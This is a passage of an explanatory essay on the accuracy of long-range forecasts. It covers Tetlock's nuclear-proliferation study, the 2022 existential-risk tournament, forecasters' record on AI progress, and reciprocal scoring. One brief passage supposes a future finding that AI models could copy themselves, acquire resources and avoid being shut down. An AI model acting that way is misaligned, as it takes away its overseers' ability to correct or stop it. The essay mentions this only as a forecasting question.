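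One plausible reason is that building a bomb takes years and leaves traces. In 1997 one forecaster wrote that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. North Korea tested nine years later. Tetlock and colleagues think that asking four questions might reproduce most of what the experts did: whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it feels its existence is threatened, whether allies or treaties could reassure it, and whether outside pressure or help could persuade it to stop. They know of no equally reliable principles for predicting when borders will change.

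The researchers had also expected experts to exaggerate the danger in their own field, because a frightening forecast makes an expert's subject seem more important. The nuclear experts did this less than the generalists. When the nuclear experts gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists.

### How much the nuclear result can support

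The experts' lead on nuclear weapons is highly significant by the study's main test (p < 0.001), but the evidence is much weaker than that p-value suggests. The test treats 126 combinations of question and horizon as separate results, yet these cover only 23 candidates, most of which appear in both years and all at several horizons. Only three candidates ever changed status, and the 5-year result depends entirely on Pakistan.

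Sceptics can also object that the questions were easy, since any newspaper reader could have ruled out Sweden or Brazil. Tetlock and colleagues reply that the experts still did better when they counted only the three countries that acquired nuclear weapons, or those three and a few other serious candidates. Counting only the three is a poor test, because anyone who gives high probabilities to everything will do well on events that happened. The second comparison is more convincing because it includes countries such as Iran, Iraq and Libya, which did not acquire them.

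Tetlock and colleagues also checked whether their results would hold if history had gone differently. When they rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons between 2008 and 2022, the experts' lead grew slightly. When they assumed an arms race in which Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya also acquired them, everyone's score became much worse and the experts' lead shrank but did not disappear. On borders, the experts still had no advantage when the researchers assumed that Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan had seceded.

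Participants made the 25-year forecasts under poor conditions. The questions were a sideline in a larger project because few people expected to find any skill at that range. Most participants answered the nuclear questions in about an hour, or roughly one probability a minute. Better conditions might well have improved the forecasts but wouldn't necessarily have changed the gap between experts and others.

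Combining forecasts helped most at the longest horizon. At 5 and 10 years, with enough forecasters, the best method tried to pool the different information each person had. At 25 years, a simple average was slightly better. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that people's disagreements over the shorter periods partly reflected real differences in knowledge, while those over 25 years were mostly noise, which averaging reduces. If so, long-range forecasts benefit more from asking several people and less from working out which of them has special knowledge.

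The study provides evidence on two of the three meanings of carrying over. Forecasts stayed more accurate than the base rate for 25 years, clearly on one topic and barely on the other. Nuclear experts were already ahead of non-experts at five years and kept their lead. But the study didn't compare people with good and bad records on short-range questions, only experts with non-experts, and it included no superforecasters.

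### Do forecasters add up risk correctly?

A forecaster can estimate the risk over the next five years well and still get the 25-year risk wrong by misjudging how risk accumulates. Someone who sees a 20% chance of a border change in the next five years, and expects the risk to stay constant, should give 36% for ten years and 67% for 25. Adding 20% for each five-year period would give 40% and 100%.

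Tetlock and colleagues used people's 5-year answers to calculate the 10-year and 25-year answers that the correct formula and simple addition would each give. People's actual answers differed from the formula's by 8 percentage points on average, and from simple addition's by 10. People whose 5-year answer was 10% or more mostly gave later answers below the formula's. They may have stuck too closely to their first number, a common mistake. They may also have expected the danger to pass, which would make lower answers reasonable.

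The answer scale makes this harder to judge. Participants could choose only multiples of 10% and were told to round down to zero any probability closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. Someone who saw a 4% risk over five years had to enter 0. At a constant rate, that risk grows to about 18% over 25 years, so the same person would correctly enter 20% for the longer period, and the two answers would look inconsistent even though the reasoning behind them was sound.

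Rounding 4% down to zero hardly affects a Brier score, adding less than 0.002 on average. But it can make the penalty under a log score infinite, so the analysis replaced every zero with 1%. Tetlock and colleagues say they should have used a scale that allowed any probability, however small.

They also argue that the more accurate forecasters were more logical, because the nuclear experts' answers were closest to the formula. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because expertise made no significant difference in their own regression to how closely people followed the formula (p = 0.31).

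In 1997 the participants also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. Turning the average answers back into constant annual risks shows how each group's view changed with the horizon:

| Years ahead | Nuclear experts | Implied annual risk | Others | Implied annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 0.5% | 13% | 1.4% |
| 25 | 11% | 0.5% | 18% | 0.8% |
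| 50 | 29% | 0.7% | 30% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 40% | 0.5% | 42% | 0.5% |

The experts' averages fit a steady risk of about half a percent a year. The others' implied annual risk falls by more than half as the horizon lengthens, as if they had started with a high estimate and then raised it too little for the extra decades. Part of that fall could come from averaging the forecasts of people who disagreed, which makes the implied annual risk decline even if each person reasons correctly. Only the 10-year difference between the groups is statistically significant.

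The experts have better scores so far because nobody used a nuclear weapon in combat between 1997 and 2022, but this is very weak evidence that they judged the risk better. The experts gave twenty-five years without nuclear use an 89% chance and the others gave it 82%, so the outcome favours the experts by less than 1.1 to 1. If there had been a nuclear war after 2007, the experts would have had the worse score, 0.40 against 0.37. The two groups also agree almost exactly about the next 50 and 100 years, so knowing which was more accurate wouldn't help anyone choose between their forecasts for 2097.

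### Sceptics and moderates

Tetlock and colleagues contrast radical sceptics with moderates, whom they call meliorists. The sceptics believe that small accidents can completely change the course of history, that nobody can measure enough of those accidents to predict them, and that any apparent long-range skill is luck. The meliorists think that some parts of the world are stable enough to forecast, because forces such as deterrence or sanctions tend to push events back on course. They expect predictability to vary with the topic and the period.

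These results seem hard to reconcile with the strong sceptical view that nothing can be predicted beyond a few years, since the nuclear experts cut the baseline's error in half at 25 years. But sceptics can fairly reply that the researchers chose favourable topics in a fairly calm period, and that expertise did not help on borders, where there were more changes. Moderates can answer that bomb-making is better understood scientifically than secession. Because each side can explain almost any result this way, Tetlock and colleagues want them to agree on tests in advance and say how far a given result would change their minds.

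They also try to project the decline beyond 25 years by fitting a curve to the scores at 5, 10 and 25 years. On that curve, border forecasts become no better than always saying 50% shortly after 50 years, while the nuclear experts still do better than that after a century. I would not put much weight on this, and neither do they. Always saying 50% is very easy to beat when most of the events don't happen, and the curve eventually rises above 0.25, which would mean that forecasters stay confident long after they have any knowledge to base their forecasts on.

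Tetlock and colleagues invent two bets to show what an agreed test might look like. They measure the experts' advantage as an effect size, the average difference in scores divided by how much that difference varies between questions. A sceptic might bet that the advantage beyond five years is zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A moderate might bet on 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The nuclear experts' actual advantage across all three horizons was 0.40, and the border experts were behind by 0.08.

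If all 126 nuclear results were independent, an advantage of 0.40 would be about 34 times as probable under the moderate's bet as under the sceptic's. If they are only as informative as 23 independent results, one for each candidate, the ratio drops to about 3. The border result favours the sceptic by a ratio of about 2.4 if the 40 questions are independent. Combined with the nuclear ratio of 3, this favours the moderate by a ratio of only about 1.2, which is almost no evidence about whether expertise helps in general.

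A larger study would need more topics and more countries. More forecasters would make each group's average more precise, but there would still be only three countries that acquired nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that each school choose questions it expects the other to find difficult, so that neither can later complain that the questions were biased. They also say that the best short-range forecasters may be at a disadvantage over long periods, because they may do well by assuming that risks stay constant, which would make them the most vulnerable to error if the rate of change suddenly rose.

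## Whether short-run accuracy shows whose long-run forecasts to trust

Tetlock's 25-year study compared experts with other educated people, so it couldn't show whether people who forecast accurately on short-range questions deserve more trust on long-range ones. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, the same people answered both kinds of question. Its organisers wanted to know whether accurate short-range forecasters hold particular views about human extinction, and whether people who disagree about it can persuade one another.

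### The tournament of 2022

Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among the 169 participants. Those figures may be swapped, because 88 superforecasters answered the questions about AI risk. The experts had published on or worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or similar dangers.

Everyone estimated the risk of human extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also answered a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, described four stages:

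1. Each participant made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters and experts joined teams of experts, and they revised their forecasts together.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that each contained both groups.
4. Each team read other teams' forecasts and could revise its own again.

Participants explained their reasoning at every stage and wrote more than five million words. The organisers offered money for accuracy on questions that would resolve soon and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. For questions that would resolve later, they rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers.

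The organisers also spent about six months writing definitions. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. Extinction meant a population below 5,000. These were the median estimates for 2100, with each single cause judged by experts on that cause:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
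| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids | 0.0043% | 0.004% |

The last row suggests that the experts weren't exaggerating every risk. The two groups agreed on risks like large asteroid impacts, whose frequency scientists can estimate, and on the extent of global warming, for which there are long records and detailed models. They disagreed widely about events that have never happened.

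General outlook also mattered, as people who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and pandemics, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The experts may also have been more worried than most members of their professions. Readers of the announcement pointed out that 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts who remained were also a small, self-selected group, since 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

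### Four months without agreement

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, especially when nobody will check their forecasts. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. That pattern could also arise without this bias, because someone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it surpasses people would make ordinary forecasts for the next two years.

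Participants blamed the format. One said that replies to a comment often took more than a week, by which time the details were hard to remember, and that most of the dozen teammates used anonymous usernames. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster whose account Astral Codex Ten quotes at length, thought 59 questions spread the discussion too thinly. He also noticed nobody among the experts with substantial expertise in machine learning, though each participant saw only part of the tournament.

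A better format didn't produce agreement either. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people with sharply different views of AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. According to Karger, the participants spent 50 to 100 hours each on the subject and came to understand one another's arguments, but barely changed their estimates.

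They also looked for questions due by 2030 whose answers would change their minds. Karger says that the groups started about 25 percentage points apart, and that the participants expected the best such question to narrow that gap by about one point. So they didn't expect the next few years to show who was right about the century, partly because they disagreed mostly about timing. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. The worried group gave a 40% chance of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%.

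### The first 38 results

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions (a total that probably counts each date separately). The 38 covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and was not statistically significant.

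Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That would put the typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat two formulas that require no knowledge of the subject. One assumed that nothing would change, and the other extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change formula, and it did not beat the trend formula.

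The formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. This makes the near-equal scores harder to interpret, because a forecaster scores well on such questions mainly by expecting little to happen, which doesn't require being able to tell when a large change is coming. Forecasts of extinction depend almost entirely on judging such changes.

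The institute then compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. When it divided the participants into quarters by accuracy, the most accurate quarter was not consistently more or less worried than the others.

### What a missing correlation can mean

The simplest possibility is that 38 questions are too few to identify the best forecasters. Participants answered different selections, so many individual scores depend on fewer than 38 outcomes, and some of those outcomes were related. Noise of this kind shrinks a correlation. If *r* is the true correlation between skill and some belief, and a share *q* of the variation in scores comes from lasting skill, the correlation that researchers should expect to see is

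*r* × √*q*.

If only a quarter of the variation comes from skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.15. With 169 people, a correlation of that size would be statistically significant only about half the time.

The participants may also have been too similar in skill for a clear relationship to appear. A correlation that is clear in the whole population can nearly vanish in a group selected for ability. If the correlation were 0.5 among people in general, and skill varied half as much among the participants, it would fall to about 0.28 before any loss from noise. The public scored much lower than the participants, so wider differences in skill exist, but the comparison with risk estimates covered only the participants.

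A third possibility is that short-range skill doesn't transfer to long-range questions. Estimating next year's hydrogen price and estimating the chance that AI kills everyone may have so little in common that being good at one is no evidence of being good at the other. The data are compatible with this possibility, but we can't use them to distinguish it from the first two.

The zero correlation could occur even if short-run skill carried over perfectly to long-range questions. Suppose the true risk of some disaster is 1%. Four good forecasters say 0.7%, 0.9%, 1.1% and 1.3%, and four poor ones say 0.1%, 0.5%, 1.5% and 10%. Both groups have a median of 1%, so the good forecasters are typically no more or less worried than the poor ones, although their forecasts are much closer to the truth. Smaller disagreements among the more accurate participants would suggest this is happening, but people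 can also agree because they read the same things.

A strong correlation between short-run accuracy and estimates of extinction risk wouldn't have shown whose estimates to trust either. If the most accurate participants had given the lowest estimates, a habit of expecting little change could have explained both their accuracy and their low estimates. That habit leads to accurate forecasts on most short-range questions, whether or not it gives the right answer about extinction.

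All these comparisons relate short-range accuracy to long-range beliefs, but testing long-range accuracy requires long-range outcomes. The organisers plan to compare participants' accuracy on questions due in 2024, 2030 and 2050, which would test whether skill carries over, at least on those subjects. This comparison would not show whose estimates of extinction risk are more accurate. The superforecasters gave a 99.6% chance that AI will not cause human extinction by 2100, and the experts gave 97%, so that outcome would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1.

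### The record on AI progress

The tournament's equal overall scores conceal a clear difference on AI. Four of the resolved questions asked about well-known tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions across dozens of subjects), QuALITY (questions about long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The two groups had given these probabilities to what happened:

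| Test | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts were both too low, and the superforecasters' were lower. The superforecasters also underestimated training costs. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, their median forecast for the cost of the largest AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, while the experts' was $60 million. In 2023 Astral Codex Ten cited a leak that put the cost of GPT-4 at $63 million, so the superforecasters' figure had been exceeded more than a year before the deadline.

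One reason may be that, by McCluskey's account, many superforecasters suspected recent AI progress was the kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. They had historical grounds for this suspicion, since people had been announcing for decades that human-level AI was about 30 years away, and other celebrated technologies had done less for economic growth than their supporters had promised. McCluskey could not get them to look closely enough at the recent results to see why this time might be different.

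The misses continued after 2022. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done fairly well.

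Several of these forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025 to survey AI experts, superforecasters and the public repeatedly. Todd, who joined that August and was more optimistic about AI than most panellists, predicted a score of 32% on the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark by the end of 2026. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, again well above the panel's average, but AI scored 53% a year before then. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion in July.

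Mathematics produced the largest error. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026, 28 years before that date, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, produced by AI, that settles the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about fluid flow. According to Astral Codex Ten, top forecasters had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026 at 5% earlier that summer, when the pace of progress was already obvious.

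Todd chose which forecasts to review, and some were informal, so the review isn't a systematic score like a benchmark's. Todd had also argued publicly that progress would be fast. But Todd's own wrong forecasts also underestimated the pace, which makes it less likely that Todd chose forecasts just to look right. The review also includes forecasts that have held up so far, such as most people's expectation that there would be no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

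### One correlated miss or the wrong method?

Scott Alexander reports two views of this record among researchers. Some see one big miss that affected many related questions, and think people should conclude little from it. Others think that in AI, the usual winning approach of starting from a base rate and adjusting slightly does worse than reasoning from a big idea such as scaling laws. These laws describe how AI systems improve regularly as developers use more computing power and data.

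If the four benchmark results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But faster progress in language models could have caused all four, in which case the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the lowest of the four probabilities. Correlation would also weaken the evidence favouring the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters', from about 65 to 1 if the four results were independent to between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 if they amount to a single result. This is a modest advantage, and the institute found no difference between the groups over all 38 questions.

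The later misses are harder to explain as the same accident. By 2025 forecasters knew they had underestimated the pace of AI progress. If they had corrected for this, their new forecasts should have been about as likely to be too fast as too slow, but most were too slow again. However, AI progress sped up in 2024 and again in 2026, so forecasters may have faced two or three separate surprises. Three surprises in a row on the fast side would happen by chance one time in eight, so they would be weak evidence about anyone's forecasting method.

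In one LEAP question, the panel forecast how long a software task an AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability at the end of 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need. METR's figure was 1.5 hours when the panel began answering on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters, which imply a doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model.

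A few weeks earlier, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, had estimated that METR's task lengths were doubling every four to four and a half months. At that pace, 1.5 hours in April would become about 5.5 to 6.5 hours by the end of December. They also extrapolated from past data, but used the recent, faster part of the trend. Todd similarly attributes the early misses to forecasting halfway between the old trend and the new one. A second mistake was to treat benchmark scores as rising by equal steps. Todd now thinks a rise from 2% to 4% should count as the same amount of progress as one from 10% to 20%.

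So the failure came more from choosing the wrong part of the past than from using the past at all. The history of AI hype, the average pace since 2019 and the pace since 2024 can each serve as a base rate, and they give very different forecasts.

Errors on climate technology went the other way:

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
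| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Both groups expected too much of climate technology, by a factor of 32 or 60 for carbon capture, so they do not underestimate new technology in general. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts did in both fields, which made them more accurate on climate technology and less accurate on AI. This may help explain why the two groups came out level. Someone choosing between them for a forecast about a new technology would first have to know whether it will develop more like language models or more like carbon capture, which is most of what they are trying to find out.

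Reasoning from first principles hasn't proved reliable either. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report predicted that human-level AI would arrive in the 2050s. It estimated how much computing power such AI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain, and how fast that power was becoming available. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the report with correct assumptions about what would drive progress, but considers its date about twenty years too late. Nobody can score the date yet, but this prominent forecast also appears too slow.

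The group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, has done better. Todd estimates that events have moved at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. But the group has changed its forecast dates repeatedly. In December 2025 it pushed them back by about four years (一色, *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*). In April 2026 it moved them earlier because coding agents had improved faster than expected. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) called the latest speed-up in AI research "very unexpected" and said that automated researchers would probably surpass the best human teams in 2027. Revising quickly when evidence arrives is good practice, but large moves in both directions within a year are a reason not to rely on the current date.

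On balance, the record supports a position between the two views. The misses are too closely related to count as dozens of separate failures, but forecasters who had seen the earlier misses kept erring in the same direction, which suggests that many were still giving too much weight to an outdated trend.

Alexander says AI forecasters have the same weakness, and telling them to assume fast progress doesn't fix it. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that an AI given this instruction just raises its estimates on every AI-related question, without working out what fast progress would imply for each.

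### Panels on when human-level AI will arrive

People who distrust forecasts of human-level AI often point out that the predicted date keeps moving back. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), which reports an older survey of experts, notes that predictions tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, whenever they are made. More recent surveys don't fit that pattern neatly. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median answer was 2061 in a survey published in 2018 and 2047 in one from 2023. The median therefore went from about 43 years ahead to 24, instead of staying the same distance away. But 24 years is also very close to the usual 25, so the researchers surveyed may have been responding to real progress or returning to the usual prediction.

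Separate surveys can also give different answers because different people reply. LEAP avoids this by surveying the same people over three years. They take some care with their answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a median of 44 minutes per survey in the first three rounds.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast when AI would outperform strong professionals (those at the 90th percentile) in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if it did. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

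These dates are easy to misread because they assume that it happens this century, which the experts thought 80% likely. An overall probability of 50% therefore requires a conditional probability of 62.5% (50% divided by 80%). The experts gave conditional probabilities of 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065, so they thought it as likely as not to happen by roughly 2057.

The wording causes another difficulty, because panellists were forecasting when most of the panel would agree that such AI exists, which could be later than when it first exists. The Forecasting Research Institute has already had to correct its report of another LEAP question framed in terms of other people's views, as comments under its *Introducing LEAP* show.

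The panel is more useful for showing who changes their mind. In 2025 and again in 2026, panellists rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale on which credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Among those who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected. In 2022 superforecasters had been clearly more doubtful about AI than experts, but by 2026 their expectations had caught up with or overtaken the experts'. The 2022 and current panels contain different people, so the comparison is imperfect, but it fits the earlier finding that frequent updating best predicts accuracy.

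### From AI progress to AI risk

The experts were less wrong about AI progress, but this is only limited evidence that they are also right about the danger. The tournament's follow-up survey suggests that the two groups disagree about more than the pace of progress. Among the participants who answered it, the median superforecaster had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225% and the median expert at 2%, about nine times as high. When asked to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply, or something equally transformative, arrives by 2070, the superforecasters put the risk at 1% and the experts at 6%, still six times as high.

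Assuming fast progress therefore raised the superforecasters' estimate more than fourfold but narrowed the difference only from ninefold to sixfold. Under a different definition, based on a 15% jump in world GDP within a year, the estimates were 1% and 3%. Only 21 to 23 experts answered, so the exact ratios mean little. Most of the disagreement seems to be about what advanced AI would do and how people would respond to it, and no benchmark score is direct evidence about either.

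Other forecasters with good short-range records don't agree with the superforecasters either. In summer 2022, Metaculus users put the chance of a similarly defined global catastrophe at 30%, compared with the superforecasters' 9%. Alexander thinks this may be because Metaculus attracts people who already worry about such events. Both groups are known for accuracy on ordinary questions, so that accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which estimate is right.

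Some outcomes before 2030 could still shift opinion. In the later study of 22 people, the sceptics gave about a 1% chance that independent evaluators would find, by 2030, that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They said this finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, but they expected to learn little from the question because they thought the finding so unlikely. But superforecasters had also thought a gold-level result at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 very unlikely, so the question may be more informative than the sceptics expected.

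One of the tournament's questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared by 2030 that human-level general AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by a likelihood ratio of 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1.

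## Judging forecasts of distant and rare events before the outcome

Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 1%, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 0.1%. Their forecasts differ by a factor of ten, but their Brier scores would differ by only 0.00008 per question on average. The logarithmic score distinguishes them with fewer questions, and it can also be used to calculate how many the comparison needs.

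### The arithmetic of rare events

If the event happens, the forecaster who said 1% gets the better log score, by ln(0.01/0.001), or 2.303. If it doesn't happen, the one who said 0.1% is ahead by ln(0.999/0.99), or 0.00905. With a true chance of 1%, the average advantage of saying 1% is

0.01 × 2.303 − 0.99 × 0.00905 ≈ 0.0141 per question.

Adding up these differences over independent questions and taking the exponential gives a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the outcomes were under one set of forecasts as under the other. A ratio of 20 to 1 requires a total of ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 213 questions on average. If the true chance is 0.1% instead, the forecaster who says 0.1% gains an average of 0.0067 per question and needs about 445 questions to reach the same ratio.

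Even 213 questions often fail to settle the matter, because nearly all the evidence comes from the few events that happen. If the true chance is 1%, these are the possible results:

| Events among 213 questions | Chance of this result | What the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0.1%, by 7 to 1 |
| 1 | 25% | 1%, by 1.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 27% | 1%, by 15 to 1 |
| 3 or more | 36% | 1%, by about 150 to 1 or more |

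We can't collect a sample like this for catastrophes. If each century counts as one trial, 213 trials would take 21,300 years, and the risk would be unlikely to stay the same throughout. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38% and experts put it at 3%. For the outcomes to favour the correct forecast by 20 to 1 on average, we would need to observe about 83 independent worlds if the experts are right, or about 160 if the superforecasters are.

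Smaller disasters, such as coups or industrial accidents, happen often enough for forecasts of them to be scored, but someone who forecasts them well may still be poor at judging the risk of extinction. A forecaster's record on these questions can also mislead, because some of the events haven't happened yet. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) shows that this can distort measures of both accuracy and calibration, and that leaving out outcomes verified surprisingly early removes the bias.

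Researchers have therefore looked for ways to judge a forecast without waiting for its outcome.

### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose paying forecasters to predict one another:

1. The organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into teams that can't communicate.
2. Each person forecasts the event, knowing that the other team is answering the same question.
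3. The closer a forecast is to the other team's median, the more its author earns.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this might produce honest answers. If everyone expects the others to try to be accurate, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other doesn't guarantee careful forecasts. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, with a prize only if all three agree. They could say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these answers is stable, because once all three have settled on it, none of them can gain by changing theirs. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and everyone expects careful work to lead to the same number,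 the only stable answer is 500 million.

The method can still fail if forecasters copy a bias they expect in the other team, ignore information they think the other team lacks, do as little work as possible, or collude with a friend on the other side. Large teams give forecasters less reason to ignore information, because someone on the other team has probably found it too. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Anonymity makes collusion harder, and prizes for good explanations can discourage laziness.

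In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested the method on ten questions that would resolve within a month, about subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly told 1,284 people that prizes would depend on accuracy, on closeness to a panel of superforecasters, or on a random draw. These are the median errors, in standard deviations relative to the random-draw group's average, so more negative is better:

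| Basis for prizes | Error of the middle estimate | Error over the whole range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Closeness to superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |

On middle estimates, predicting the superforecasters worked almost exactly as well as predicting the outcome. Over the whole range, which included each person's 5th and 95th percentiles, it gave only about two thirds as much improvement as predicting the outcome, a statistically significant shortfall (p = 0.03). Forecasts of rare disasters depend on those extremes. The study's superforecasters also had their own prize for accuracy, which tied the answers others were trying to match to real outcomes, but neither team's answers have that tie on a question about 2100.

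In a second study, in summer 2020, two teams of accurate forecasters predicted how 13 policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. They thought a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would help most, saving over 40,000 lives that year. Later research supported parts of the ranking, such as the small effect of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. It found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked the best single policy.

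The two teams' combined median forecast for deaths in 2020 was 280,000. The actual number was just under 379,000, close to their 75th percentile, so it wasn't a bad miss. For 2021, the teams independently arrived at similar forecasts of about 110,000 deaths, but there were nearly 317,000 by late September.

In a survey after the tournament, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their true beliefs, by about 15% on average. This modest distortion could be larger when people know the other team disagrees with them. A superforecaster who believes the risk of AI extinction is 0.4% should answer about 3% if paid to match the experts. If the organisers instead paid superforecasters to match superforecasters and experts to match experts, both groups could earn full prizes without changing their answers. The 2022 tournament used this kind of payment for its distant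 questions, and the groups still disagreed. The argument for reciprocal scoring depends on careful people reaching the same conclusion, which the two groups have not done on extinction.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes using the same technique to judge other things that no outcome will settle soon: explanations, ways of reducing risk, and how informative short-range questions are about distant dangers.

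### Checking forecasts against the rules of probability

Anyone can check forecasts for contradictions without waiting for the outcome. If someone gives an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening, at least one of those probabilities must be wrong. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is consistent if and only if nobody could make a guaranteed profit by betting against it at those odds. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book.

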